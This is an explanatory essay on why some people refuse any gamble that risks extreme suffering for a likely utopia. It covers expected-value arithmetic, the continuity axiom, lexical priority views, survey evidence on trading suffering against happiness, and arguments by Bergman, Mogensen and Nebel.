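# Small Chances of Extreme Suffering: Why Some People Refuse Any Gamble on Utopia

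## The gamble between utopia and hell, and how expected value judges it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard advice is to compare options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists and policy analysts normally apply this method to catastrophes as well as to everyday risks. This method implies that if a catastrophe is unlikely enough, a good enough prize makes it worth risking.

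Some people reject that consequence when the catastrophe is extreme suffering, such as torture or the worst pains known. They would turn down a near-certain utopia if it came with any chance of such suffering, however small. Whether they are mistaken depends partly on ethics (can happiness make up for torture?) and partly on decision theory (how much should a tiny probability reduce the weight of a terrible outcome?).

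A simple choice between two futures shows the disagreement. One is a safe world, decent but unremarkable, with a value of 10. The other, the utopia gamble, leads to a hell worth minus *H* with probability *p*, and otherwise to a utopia worth 1,000. *H* is a positive number measuring how bad the hell is. The units are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes affect the choice.

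### The arithmetic

The safe world has an expected value of 10, since nothing about it is uncertain. The expected value of the gamble is

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × *H*

and this comes to more than 10 whenever *H* is smaller than 990/*p* − 1,000. So for each chance of hell there is a break-even point. If hell is worse than that, expected value favours the safe world, and otherwise it favours the gamble.

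| Chance of hell (*p*) | Break-even value of *H* |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 98,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,899,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 990 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 990 billion |

Whatever finite number someone picks for *H*, the gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of hell is small enough. The chance has to be below roughly 1 in 1,000 if *H* is a million, and below roughly 1 in a billion if *H* is a trillion.

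The method looks reasonable in less extreme cases. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people in expectation, and many donors would think that a good reason to choose it.

### Where the numbers come from

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, distinguish two accounts of what "a value of 1,000" means. On the first, there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, independent of any gambles, and the numbers represent those facts. On the second, "how much better" is ambiguous until we define it in terms of gambles, and the numbers are chosen so that the expected-value rule ranks gambles correctly.

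Decision theorists usually measure utility in the second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, we offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Expected utility is the same weighted sum as expected value, but with these utilities in place of values. Expected value theory is the special case in which utilities and values coincide.

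For the utopia gamble, the measurement puts hell at the bottom of the scale and utopia at the top. Someone who finds a 99% chance of utopia and a 1% chance of hell exactly as good as the safe world sets *H* at 98,000. Someone who is indifferent only when the chance of hell is 1 in a million sets it at about 990 million. But a person who refuses at every chance above zero never reaches a point of indifference, so the procedure never produces an *H* for her. Repeating the arithmetic to her with a smaller *p* does little good, because it assumes a finite *H* and she denies that there is one.

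### The four axioms, and the one that refusal breaks

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person has to accept for such numbers to exist. They proved that someone ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of numbers to outcomes, if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. The traveller can rank Bangkok against Cardiff, or else she doesn't mind which she gets.
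- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Someone who prefers utopia to the safe world, and the safe world to hell, prefers utopia to hell.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Bangkok is as good as some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third thing into two options does not change which is preferable. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip for tea or nothing to a coin flip for coffee or nothing.

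All of these can be disputed. Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, there are a hundred numbered tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both options, many people prefer the option with the $2,500 prize. Since both options changed in the same way, independence implies that people's preferences should have stayed the same.

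Refusing the utopia gamble is a different kind of violation. At *p* = 0 the gamble is utopia, which is better than the safe world, and at *p* = 1 it is hell, which is worse. Continuity requires some chance in between at which the gamble and the safe world are equally good. Someone who refuses the gamble at every chance above zero violates continuity because she prefers the gamble at *p* = 0 and the safe world at every higher *p*, and is never indifferent between them.

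She need not violate anything else. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* examines a rule that makes this easy to check. The rule gives each option two numbers. The first is minus its probability of catastrophe, and the second is its ordinary expected utility, leaving the catastrophe aside. The option with the higher first number wins, and the second number is used only to break ties. The safe world scores (0, 10), while the utopia gamble with a 1-in-a-million chance of hell scores about (−0.000001, 1,000). The safe world wins because 0 is higher than −0.000001, so the gamble's 1,000 doesn't affect the ranking.

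This rule orders options the way a dictionary orders words. It is complete because any two options are either ranked or tied, and transitive because the rankings never form a loop. It also satisfies independence. Mixing two options half-and-half with the same third option halves the gap between their first numbers and the gap between their second numbers, which doesn't change which option ranks higher.

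The rule also does better than setting *H* to infinity. Smith (2025) points out in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a 1-in-2 chance of hell and a 1-in-a-billion chance would come out equally bad. Under the rule, which assigns two numbers to each option, the smaller chance is always preferable.

### Is it irrational to break continuity?

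The usual case for continuity starts from ordinary behaviour. Many people think that no probability of death, however low, would be worth risking for $10. Yet the same people, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and crossing a street carries a very small chance of death. They act as continuity requires, even if their stated principle conflicts with it. Someone who refuses the utopia gamble can accept this about death and insist that torture is different. But a street accident can also end in agony, so she would still have to explain why crossing the street is acceptable.

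A more formal argument uses money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave a person paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a professor who has circular preferences among three job contracts. The professor pays the dean $20 for each swap and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer. Gustafsson argues that people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence can all be exploited this way. For continuity, he offers a weaker argument, which he describes as almost a money-pump argument.

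Suppose the person who refuses the utopia gamble already holds a ticket that will give her utopia, except for a 1-in-a-trillion chance of hell. She prefers the safe world to this ticket. She also prefers a guaranteed but slightly worse utopia to the safe world. By transitivity, she would give up a fixed amount of utopia's value to make it certain, and that amount does not shrink as the chance of hell shrinks. On the numbers above, she would give up almost 990 of utopia's 1,000 units to remove a 1-in-a-trillion chance of hell, or a 1-in-a-trillion-trillion chance.

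That bargain looks strange, but she does get something for her money. Gustafsson mentions a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which compares two gambles by the probabilities of their outcomes, starting with the worst outcome and working upwards. It violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no sequence of trades can force a sure loss on someone who follows it. He also concedes that an infinite difference in preference might justify paying such a price. I think the formal argument shows how much a person gives up by refusing the gamble, but someone who believes nothing could compensate for hell already expected to give up that much.

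### Two thresholds and two catastrophes

The word "threshold" has two unrelated meanings in this debate. A severity threshold is a level of suffering above which happiness can no longer compensate. A probability threshold, which philosophers also call a de minimis level, is a chance below which people may ignore a possible outcome altogether. Raising either threshold leads to fewer refusals, because fewer outcomes count as hell or more chances of hell are small enough to ignore.

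A person can combine a probability threshold with absolute priority for the gravest harms. Smith's procedure first discards outcomes whose probability is below the threshold and adjusts the remaining probabilities, then gives absolute priority to the gravest remaining harms. With a threshold of 1 in a billion, someone following this procedure could refuse the utopia gamble when the chance of hell is 1 in a million and accept it when the chance is 1 in 10 billion.

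Extinction and extreme suffering are both catastrophes, but they affect the gamble's expected value differently. If a painless extinction replaces the hell in the gamble, and an empty future has a value of zero, the expected value is 1,000 × (1 − *p*). This is higher than the value of the safe world at any chance of extinction below 99%. On this scale, extinction only removes the good that would otherwise have existed. A hell has a negative value, and the set-up doesn't limit how negative it can be. Writers on the subject call a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk, as distinct from a risk of extinction.

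Extinction and suffering also differ in whether they come in degrees. Stefánsson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that extinction is binary. Humanity either dies out or it doesn't, and a near miss is different in kind. Suffering varies in intensity, duration and number of victims. Anyone who gives preventing suffering absolute priority above some level has to say where that level is, and why a pain just below it should count so differently.

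### Routes to refusal

People can arrive at "no" from quite different starting points:

- On a lexical view, some bads take absolute priority, so that no amount of lesser goods outweighs them; in the version that the reference entry *Negative utilitarianism* describes as a lexical threshold view, this applies only to suffering beyond a certain amount, and happiness can outweigh the rest.
- Someone can give suffering a finite but enormous weight, for instance by setting *H* at a trillion, which means refusing at 1 in a million and accepting at 1 in 10 billion.
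- Someone can put a ceiling on the value of utopia: if the best possible world is worth 11 rather than 1,000, the break-even *H* at a 1-in-a-million chance of hell drops from about 990 million to about a million.
- Someone can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, as in the risk-weighted expected utility of the philosopher Lara Buchak, who keeps most of the standard axioms but weakens the counterpart of independence.
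- Someone can object to imposing the risk on others, and hold that a person may gamble with her own future but not with the futures of people who have not agreed to it.

The second and third routes are consistent with continuity, so someone who takes either one refuses the gamble only when the chance of hell is above some level. Someone with a lexical view refuses it at any chance above zero, unless they add a probability threshold.

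A rival to all of these is the view that tiny chances may be ignored. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces this view to the eighteenth-century mathematicians Nicolaus and Daniel Bernoulli, and it still has defenders. They treat a sufficiently small probability as zero whatever is at stake, partly to avoid recklessness, which means preferring an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain to any sure good. Once *p* is small enough, their rule accepts the utopia gamble, as expected value does. But expected value accepts it because utopia outweighs the chance of hell, while their rule ignores that chance altogether, so the size of *H* makes no difference, even if it is infinite.

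## A survey question about heaven and hell: how many people refuse

In 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked his Twitter and Tumblr followers a question close to the utopia gamble. How certain of going to heaven would they have to be to prefer a world with both heaven and hell to one where death ends in oblivion? According to his *Survey Results* (2016), 320 of the 1,090 respondents (about 29%) demanded certainty, and 69 said they would accept certain damnation. The other answers were spread between these extremes.

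We can use the arithmetic of the utopia gamble to calculate from each answer how bad the person thinks hell is, or *H*. If oblivion is worth zero and heaven is worth 1,000, someone who needs a 50% chance of heaven puts *H* at 1,000, making hell exactly as bad as heaven is good. Someone who needs 90% puts *H* at 9,000, and someone who needs 99% puts it at 99,000. No finite *H* matches an answer of 100%, which is what we would expect from a person who breaks continuity.

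The 29% who answered 100 probably include some people who would accept a tiny chance of hell. Someone willing to accept a 1-in-a-million chance should have answered 99.9999%, but may have just written 100. The sample was also unusual, because it consisted of Alexander's followers who chose to take part, many of whom enjoy philosophical puzzles. One of his other questions used the word "utils" (units of happiness) without explaining it.

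Alexander expected the answers to reflect a general preference for oblivion over suffering, or the reverse, so he asked other questions too, such as whether people would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their lives working 16-hour days as a McDonald's cashier. Answers to most of the questions correlated, but not strongly, so someone's refusal to gamble with hell only slightly predicts their other choices.

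### What respondents thought they were choosing

Alexander didn't say what hell was like, and readers imagined very different things. In the comments under the results, some pictured torture lasting trillions of years, and others pictured boredom or the absence of God. One wrote that a 60/40 chance would be enough for the more entertaining versions of hell, but that the really bad ones would require near-certainty of heaven. Another had entered 50%, but said that 0 or 100 would have been more honest, depending on the hell. If the survey had described hell more clearly and made it sound worse, more people would probably have refused.

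The 69 people who accepted damnation are harder to interpret. Alexander suspected that some had entered their number the wrong way round, because the expected correlations got a little stronger when he deleted every answer below 50. Others meant their answer, including an atheist who put 0% because they feared the end of consciousness, and pushing a stone up a hill for eternity seemed bearable by comparison.

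Alexander also told people to answer selfishly, as if nobody else would be affected. This removes one reason to refuse, the objection to gambling with other people's futures, so the answers are poor evidence about what respondents would choose for a whole population. At least one person still considered others, asking for only a 5% chance of heaven because the thought of all humans dissolving into nothingness horrified them.

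Hell is also traditionally a punishment, and some people approve of it, which complicates the answers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a newer survey of 1,084 people in the US, the UK and Pakistan. In each country, between 11% and 14% of respondents both favoured creating an eternal hell for evil people if none existed and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. These respondents don't always see extreme suffering as bad. A question about torture assigned by lottery, with no judge, would be a cleaner test.

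### Trade-offs without any risk

A person who turns down a 99.9% chance of heaven might be reacting to the odds or to hell itself. We can separate these two reactions by looking at studies where the suffering is certain.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, asked such a question in 2015 in *A small mechanical turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*. He paid about 100 workers a dollar each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and got 99 usable responses. In the question, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful and interesting life to anyone who first agrees to burn in flames for one minute. About 45% said they would refuse no matter how many years they were offered.

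Tomasik cautioned that respondents may have suspected a trick, assumed that their burns would never heal, or not wanted the extra years. He added that the answer options may also have influenced them, since a single option covered everything from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion years.

The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman got an even more extreme result in a 2001 pilot study with only 14 participants, which Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) describe in *Population ethical intuitions*. Pressing a button would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give somebody else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. Nobody was willing to press it. When Rozin and Royzman asked how much pleasure would be enough, the lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes. In the second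 version, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

Caviola and colleagues studied which worlds people think are good, apart from what people would do to bring them about. In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some constantly feel as if they are falling in love and the rest constantly feel as if someone is torturing them. On average, participants said about 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Other participants imagined lives that mix both kinds of experience, and on average they said 75% of the time would have to be happy. The two groups included 474 people in total.

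This works out to roughly three happy people for every tortured one, which is far from refusal. If we apply this ratio to the utopia gamble, *H* is 3,000, and the gamble is better than the safe world whenever the chance of hell is below about 25%.

The average could hide some refusers, though. Someone who thinks that no happiness makes up for torture should answer 100%, and someone who weighs the two equally should answer 51%. An even mix of the two groups would also average about 75%. The actual answers were less spread out than that, but a minority could still be refusers.

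In Study 1b, 356 participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Each then judged one of four worlds.

| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 2.6 |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 4.5 |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | 1.6 |
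| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 1.8 |

Participants adjusted their answers in the right direction, but by surprisingly little. Very mild happiness is +1 on this scale, so if every point counted equally, 99% of people would have to be mildly happy to outweigh suffering at −100. Participants asked for only 82%. When the happy people were in perfect bliss and the others were barely unhappy, equal weighting would require about 1%, but participants asked for 62%. People who answer like this are not multiplying intensity by the number of people, so I wouldn't put much weight on three to one as a measure of how much worse they think suffering is.

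### How much the wording matters

The same researchers tried other wordings in pilot studies. In one, they asked 172 people how many generally happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it, if 10 other people in it would generally suffer. The median answer was 100 for each person who suffers, even though the question didn't mention torture. In another, they asked how many *times* more extremely happy people than extremely unhappy people a world would need. The median was 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 when they asked for percentages.

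Wording affects many kinds of moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. They found a moderate effect, about half a standard deviation, along with evidence of publication bias.

Bruers (2025) notes in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"* that some of Caviola and colleagues' results seem to contradict each other. In Study 2a, 157 participants considered a world of a million neutral people. They judged that adding one extremely happy person was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad, so they did not give suffering extra weight in this case.

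Bruers suspects that the extra weight in Studies 1a to 1c is a framing effect. Reinstein, who summarised the evaluation for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, suggests checking this by also asking what percentages would make the world *negative* overall. If people said that 75% would have to be unhappy, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally and wanting a clear majority before calling a world good or bad. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and didn't find any.

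Many people choose outright refusal when a survey offers it as an answer, including when there is no risk. But we can't tell from these surveys what share of the public would refuse.

### Dread and the appeal of certainty

Perhaps refusers ignore the odds. When an outcome is frightening enough, people may hardly notice whether its chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Psychologists call this probability neglect. Such neglect would discredit a refusal, because the refuser would be overlooking something she would probably care about if she noticed it.

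But Tomasik's respondents could not have been neglecting probability, since the minute of burning was certain. A better test would ask refusers to compare two different chances of hell. Someone who neglects probability should hardly care whether the chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in a billion, while someone who gives hell absolute priority should always prefer the smaller chance. Each of Alexander's respondents gave only one number, so their answers fit either explanation.

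People also like certainty for its own sake, which psychologists call the certainty effect. This may be why so many take the sure $2,400 in Allais's example. In Alexander's question, choosing oblivion rules out hell, and that certainty may be part of its appeal.

To test whether the certainty effect explains a refusal, we could add a 1% chance of hell to the oblivion option and ask whether the refuser would accept a 1.0001% chance of hell in return for a good chance of heaven. If she would, then she cared about the guarantee of avoiding hell, and she doesn't give avoiding hell absolute priority. Her original refusal would have little practical importance, because no real option guarantees that nobody will ever be tortured. If she still refused, the certainty effect wouldn't explain it.

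### Things people will not trade

Many people would not sell a child at any price, and would think less of anyone who asked the price. Psychologists call commitments like this protected values. The participants who would not press Rozin and Royzman's button, however many people would benefit, seem to hold a value of this kind.

It is less clear what they were protecting. Pressing the button means hurting a stranger, and someone with a rule against hurting strangers would refuse whatever she thought about pain and pleasure. The pilot studies fit this reading, since people wanted about 100 happy people per sufferer when they had to create the world themselves, but about three when they only had to judge it. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) also suggests that people may give suffering much more weight when they feel responsible for the outcome. A protected value of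 this kind supports refusing to impose the utopia gamble on others, but gives much less support to refusing it for oneself, as Tomasik's respondents did.

The answer "no amount" also deserves less trust if it comes from difficulty imagining large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people were willing to pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Similarly, someone who can't feel the difference between a thousand happy years and a trillion may say that no number is enough.

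Crossing the street for a $10 bill also poses a problem for people who refuse the gamble. A refuser could reply that she doesn't think about an agonising accident when she steps off the kerb, and perhaps that she should leave the money where it is. But if she thinks about the risk and crosses anyway, she doesn't give avoiding agony absolute priority.

### The evolutionary argument

Bad events generally affect our feelings and choices more than good ones do, which psychologists call negativity bias. Contestabile repeats an evolutionary explanation from Caviola and colleagues that failing to avoid a danger can kill an animal, while missing an opportunity usually does less harm.

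A critic of the refusal can argue that natural selection gave us the sense that suffering matters more than happiness because that sense kept our ancestors alive. It would have done so whether or not suffering really matters more, so our having the sense is no evidence that it is correct.

One reply is that natural selection may have changed the experiences as well as our judgments about them. A fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one act of sex increases it, so evolution may have made the worst pains much more intense than the best pleasures. In that case, people who think the badness of torture outweighs the goodness of falling in love may be right about how the two feel.

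Contestabile favours an explanation in terms of experience, because participants gave similar answers about people in a population and moments in a life. I don't find this convincing, because someone who thought that suffering deserved extra moral weight would also answer both questions similarly.

In Study 1c, which is more informative, Caviola and colleagues told 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equally intense. The average answer was still about 61%, so differences in intensity probably don't explain everything. But the most common answer was 51%, which is what someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would say. The possible framing effect that Bruers identified also applies here.

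A defender of the refusal can also point out that natural selection made us value happiness. If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, we lose our reason to want utopia along with our reason to fear hell. The critic might answer that she accepts both values and questions only the extra weight on suffering. That seems fair, but she then needs an independent way to determine the correct weight.

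Negativity bias doesn't explain refusal at any odds. Giving suffering three times or a hundred times the weight of happiness makes *H* larger but still finite. Correcting for the bias would make cautious people more willing to gamble, but it wouldn't give a strict refuser any reason to change her mind.

### What people in agony know

Most people who answer these questions have never experienced extreme suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, points out in *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* that someone answering a survey in comfort may judge a trade-off quite differently from someone being tortured. The Center lists as an open question whether torture victims would relive their torture for any amount of good life.

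Commenters on Alexander's results disagreed sharply about pain. One preferred an eternity of pain to oblivion, partly because they found pain at least interesting. Another, who had been in too much pain to move and would gladly have died, replied that pain "is not interesting or preferable to monotony in any way, not remotely."

People with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of excruciating pain around one eye, give similar accounts. One sufferer wrote that "you'd rather die than go through another attack." Someone with chronic pain said they would rather chop off an arm than have the pain even once more. If comfortable people underestimate how bad such pain is, more of them should refuse the gamble than currently do.

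A person in agony may misjudge in the opposite direction. She may be unable to care about future happiness, however great, and might agree to almost anything to stop the pain. We wouldn't normally treat choices made in that state as her considered view. Nobody has lived in utopia either, so respondents may be underestimating heaven as badly as they underestimate hell.

Asking people afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because memories of pain fade. The commenter who described being unable to move said that his wife, who is immune to a common local anaesthetic, once had a root canal without working pain relief and no longer remembers it. If she said today that she would go through it again for some reward, it would be hard to know how much to trust her answer.

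Testimony is good evidence that extreme pain is worse than most of us imagine. But the people quoted here were comparing their pain with death or the loss of an arm, not deciding whether to accept it in return for a thousand years of bliss. Even someone who remembers the pain perfectly would need an ethical view about whether happiness could make up for it.

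## Seventy years of torture for any amount of happiness

In 2025 Aaron Bergman proposed a choice with no risk in it. You could accept seventy years of the worst torture imaginable, followed by as much happiness as you like, lasting until the heat death of the universe if you wish. Bergman would turn this down. He thinks some suffering is so bad that no happiness can make up for it, whether the happiness goes to the victim or to other people.

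Bergman is unusual in defending this lexical view as a version of utilitarianism. Utilitarians hold that we should maximize total well-being, counting everyone equally, and they normally assume that enough happiness outweighs any suffering.

### Adding up welfare without a single number line

Bergman reduces utilitarianism to five commitments. Whether an action is right depends on its consequences. The only consequences that matter are how well or badly sentient beings feel. Everyone's feelings count equally. The value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it. More welfare is better. These commitments don't specify what kind of quantity welfare is.

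People usually assume that every pleasure and pain has a place on one number line, where a nice day at the beach might be 15 and a papercut −2. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means you can exceed any number by adding a positive number to itself enough times. So if a torture is worth −2 billion, about 133 million days at the beach would outweigh it.

Bergman agrees that fifty people enjoying a massage is 25% better than forty, and that suffering for twice as long is twice as bad. But he doubts that different intensities of feeling can be compared proportionally.

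To show that utilitarians don't need the number line, Bergman describes each world by a pair (S, H). S counts the episodes of catastrophic suffering, and H is a whole number that sums up all the ordinary goods and bads. To combine two populations, you add their S values and add their H values. He then ranks worlds in dictionary order, as the two-number rule for gambles did. The world with the smaller S is better, and H matters only when the S values are equal.

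Suppose a modest world is at (0, 10), and adding a huge, happy population and one victim of catastrophic suffering might turn it into (1, 1,000,000,000,000). The modest world is better because 0 is less than 1, whatever the second numbers are. Everyone still counts equally under this ordering, and totals are still sums. Bergman acknowledges that the ordering violates the continuity axiom when applied to gambles.

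This shows that a utilitarian can consistently deny that happiness outweighs everything. But it doesn't show anything about pain. Someone could build the same model with papercuts in torture's place, so Bergman needs a separate argument that torture belongs there.

### The egoist who lives every life

For that argument he imagines a perfectly rational egoist. She makes no logical mistakes, knows exactly what every possible experience feels like, and cares only about her own pleasure and pain. She will also live through every life in the world, so her selfish choice between two worlds is the same as the utilitarian's moral choice.

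Bergman predicts that she would refuse the torture deal, because he would refuse it himself and doesn't expect that becoming perfectly rational would change his mind. He also thinks that if he took the deal, he would look back on it after the torture as a terrible mistake.

Bergman's argument is weakest in the step from him to the egoist, because she knows what a trillion years of bliss feels like and he doesn't. One commenter on the argument thought she should accept the offer, and asked how Bergman could tell whether no amount of bliss would be enough or whether it would just take an enormous amount. If 10 billion years and 10^100 years of bliss seem equally obviously too little to him, his reaction no longer depends on the size of the offer.

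Small changes to the deal may also change people's answers. Someone who refuses seventy years of torture might accept seventy minutes, or might accept the full seventy years if the bliss went to other people. If the suffering is beyond compensation, neither change should matter. Bergman replied that one human lifetime seems a fair central case, and that keeping the choice self-interested makes the answer more trustworthy. He presents the egoist as evidence, not proof. He would be largely satisfied if a reader followed his reasoning and honestly said they would accept a lifetime of being boiled alive for enough happiness.

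Bergman also argues that, while every moral theory sometimes has to allow suffering to prevent worse suffering, a utilitarian who thinks happiness can outweigh any suffering must accept more than this. They must prefer a world with enough happy people and one being who boils alive for a trillion years to a world with neither. Bergman reports that many of his utilitarian friends recoil from this.

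Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives a reason to be careful with such reactions. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city's happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Leaving does nothing to reduce the child's suffering, so Mogensen thinks readers sympathise because the city is wronging her. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't come from her suffering, but that rescuing her would destroy that happiness. He no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. This weakens Bergman's appeal to package deals, but not the case of the egoist, who isn't using anybody else.

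### A price that rises to infinity

A lexical view looks arbitrary if ten happy years can make up for one pain but nothing can make up for another that is barely worse. Bergman tries to avoid this with a curve. The horizontal axis shows something physical that increases with suffering, such as activity in the neurons that signal pain. The height of the curve shows how much happiness, also measured physically, the ideal egoist would want in return for that suffering. The curve climbs faster and faster, and goes to infinity at the severity threshold.

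He leaves the exact shape open, but one simple formula that behaves this way is *s* / (5 − *s*), where *s* is the severity of the suffering and 5 is the threshold.

| Severity (*s*) | Happiness required |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 4 |
| 4.9 | 49 |
| 4.99 | 499 |
| 4.9999 | 49,999 |
| 5 or more | no amount is enough |

As a pain approaches the threshold, the amount of happiness needed to make up for it grows past any finite number. Bergman thinks this is the radical part of his view. He considers the further step to infinity fairly small once someone agrees that making up for a certain pain would take 10^(10^10) happy lives.

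However, no one has to take that step. Bergman originally wrote that if the happiness needed to offset suffering grows without limit, there must be a threshold beyond which no amount is enough. A commenter pointed out that *s*² also grows without limit, yet it is finite for every value of *s*. On that curve, worse suffering always takes more happiness to offset, but some finite amount is always enough. Bergman agreed that he had made a mistake.

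It is also unclear what difference it makes in practice to say that some suffering can't be outweighed by any finite amount of happiness. Bergman notes that the universe can hold only so much happiness, so even a finite amount could be more than will ever exist. Another commenter suggested using a very large finite amount instead, such as trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh one second of a cluster headache. Someone with that view could refuse the torture deal for any realistic amount of happiness and still accept the utopia gamble when the chance of hell is small enough.

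### Mogensen's five premises

Mogensen shows how to reach a lexical view without asking anyone to imagine trading torture for happiness. He wants to find out what we would have to give up to avoid this view, which he doesn't endorse.

His argument concerns whole lives. The conclusion is that some lives are so bad that adding even one of them makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. It follows from five premises:

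- Completeness: we can compare any two populations.
- Transitivity: "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison of populations to the next.
- Separability: adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which of them is better.
- Torture against numbers: some population of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
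- Good lives against numbers: take any group of good lives, however large and however excellent, and any kind of bad life, however mild. Adding the good lives together with enough of the bad ones makes the world worse.

Suppose that a single tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones. If we repeat this step, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones. But we have assumed that ten billion tortured lives are worse than *any* number of slightly bad ones. So one tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

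Adding an enormous crowd of happy people would make the world worse if enough slightly bad lives were added too. A single tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives put together, so adding the happy crowd along with one tortured life would also make the world worse.

Giving up any of the premises has a cost.

| If we give up | We have to accept |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | A weaker version of the conclusion, in which some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is beyond compensation |
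| Transitivity | That "at least as good as" can fail to carry over from one comparison to the next |
| Separability | That whether it is good to have children may depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were |
| Torture against numbers | That enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, or that we can't always rank the two |
| Good lives against numbers | That some lives are so good that they make up for any number of slightly bad ones |

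Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability nearly as compelling. Giving up completeness, by saying that tortured and slightly bad populations are sometimes impossible to rank, is more plausible but gains little. Adding ten billion tortured lives would then never count as an improvement, no matter how many blissful lives came with them, though it might not count as a change for the worse either. One estimate he cites puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, so even a tiny share of them could exceed ten billion.

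That leaves a choice between the last two premises. Someone who gives up the premise about torture can keep ordinary addition, but must then believe that enough mildly disappointing lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Keeping the premise means giving torture absolute priority over mild disappointment, which leaves open whether happiness can outweigh torture.

The premise about good lives is the least familiar of the five, and Mogensen suggests that it affects how we should judge the actual world. There are roughly 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens, and many wild animals die soon after birth. If lives like these are slightly bad and the premise is true, they could easily outweigh all the good in human lives. Someone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject the premise, whatever they think about torture.

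### Whether anything good can compete with torture

In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel develops a theory that rejects the premise about good lives. He splits well-being into an important dimension, which might include friendship, knowledge and autonomy, and a trivial one, which might include mild pleasures and discomforts. A horrible life scores below zero on the important dimension, while a life that is nearly worth living scores zero there and slightly below zero on the trivial one.

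Nebel finds it too extreme to use the trivial dimension only to break ties, because one horrible life would then be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. His lexical-threshold view uses two cut-offs, Δ for the important dimension and δ for the trivial one. Population X is better than population Y if X is ahead on the important dimension by more than Δ. If the lead is smaller, X is still better if it is at least level on the trivial dimension, or if its important lead divided by its trivial shortfall is greater than Δ/δ. If neither population is better by these rules, and they aren't exactly level, we can't rank them.

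Suppose that Δ is 100 and δ is 1,000. A lead of 10 on the important dimension makes up for a shortfall of less than 100 on the trivial dimension. If the lead is still 10 but the shortfall is 5,000, neither population is better. A lead of 150 makes up for any shortfall on the trivial dimension.

Nebel illustrates this with a prisoner who faces years of torture. We can either spare her some of it or cure many people's minor headaches. If we can spare her only a few hours and enough people have headaches, he thinks either choice is permissible. If we can spare her a year, he thinks curing the headaches would be wrong, however many people have them.

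This theory gives little support to anyone who refuses utopia, because scores on the important dimension can be positive or negative and add like ordinary numbers. If a tortured life scores −50 and a flourishing life scores +10, six flourishing lives more than make up for the tortured one. In Bergman's pairs, by contrast, the first number counts only suffering, so adding good things cannot reduce it.

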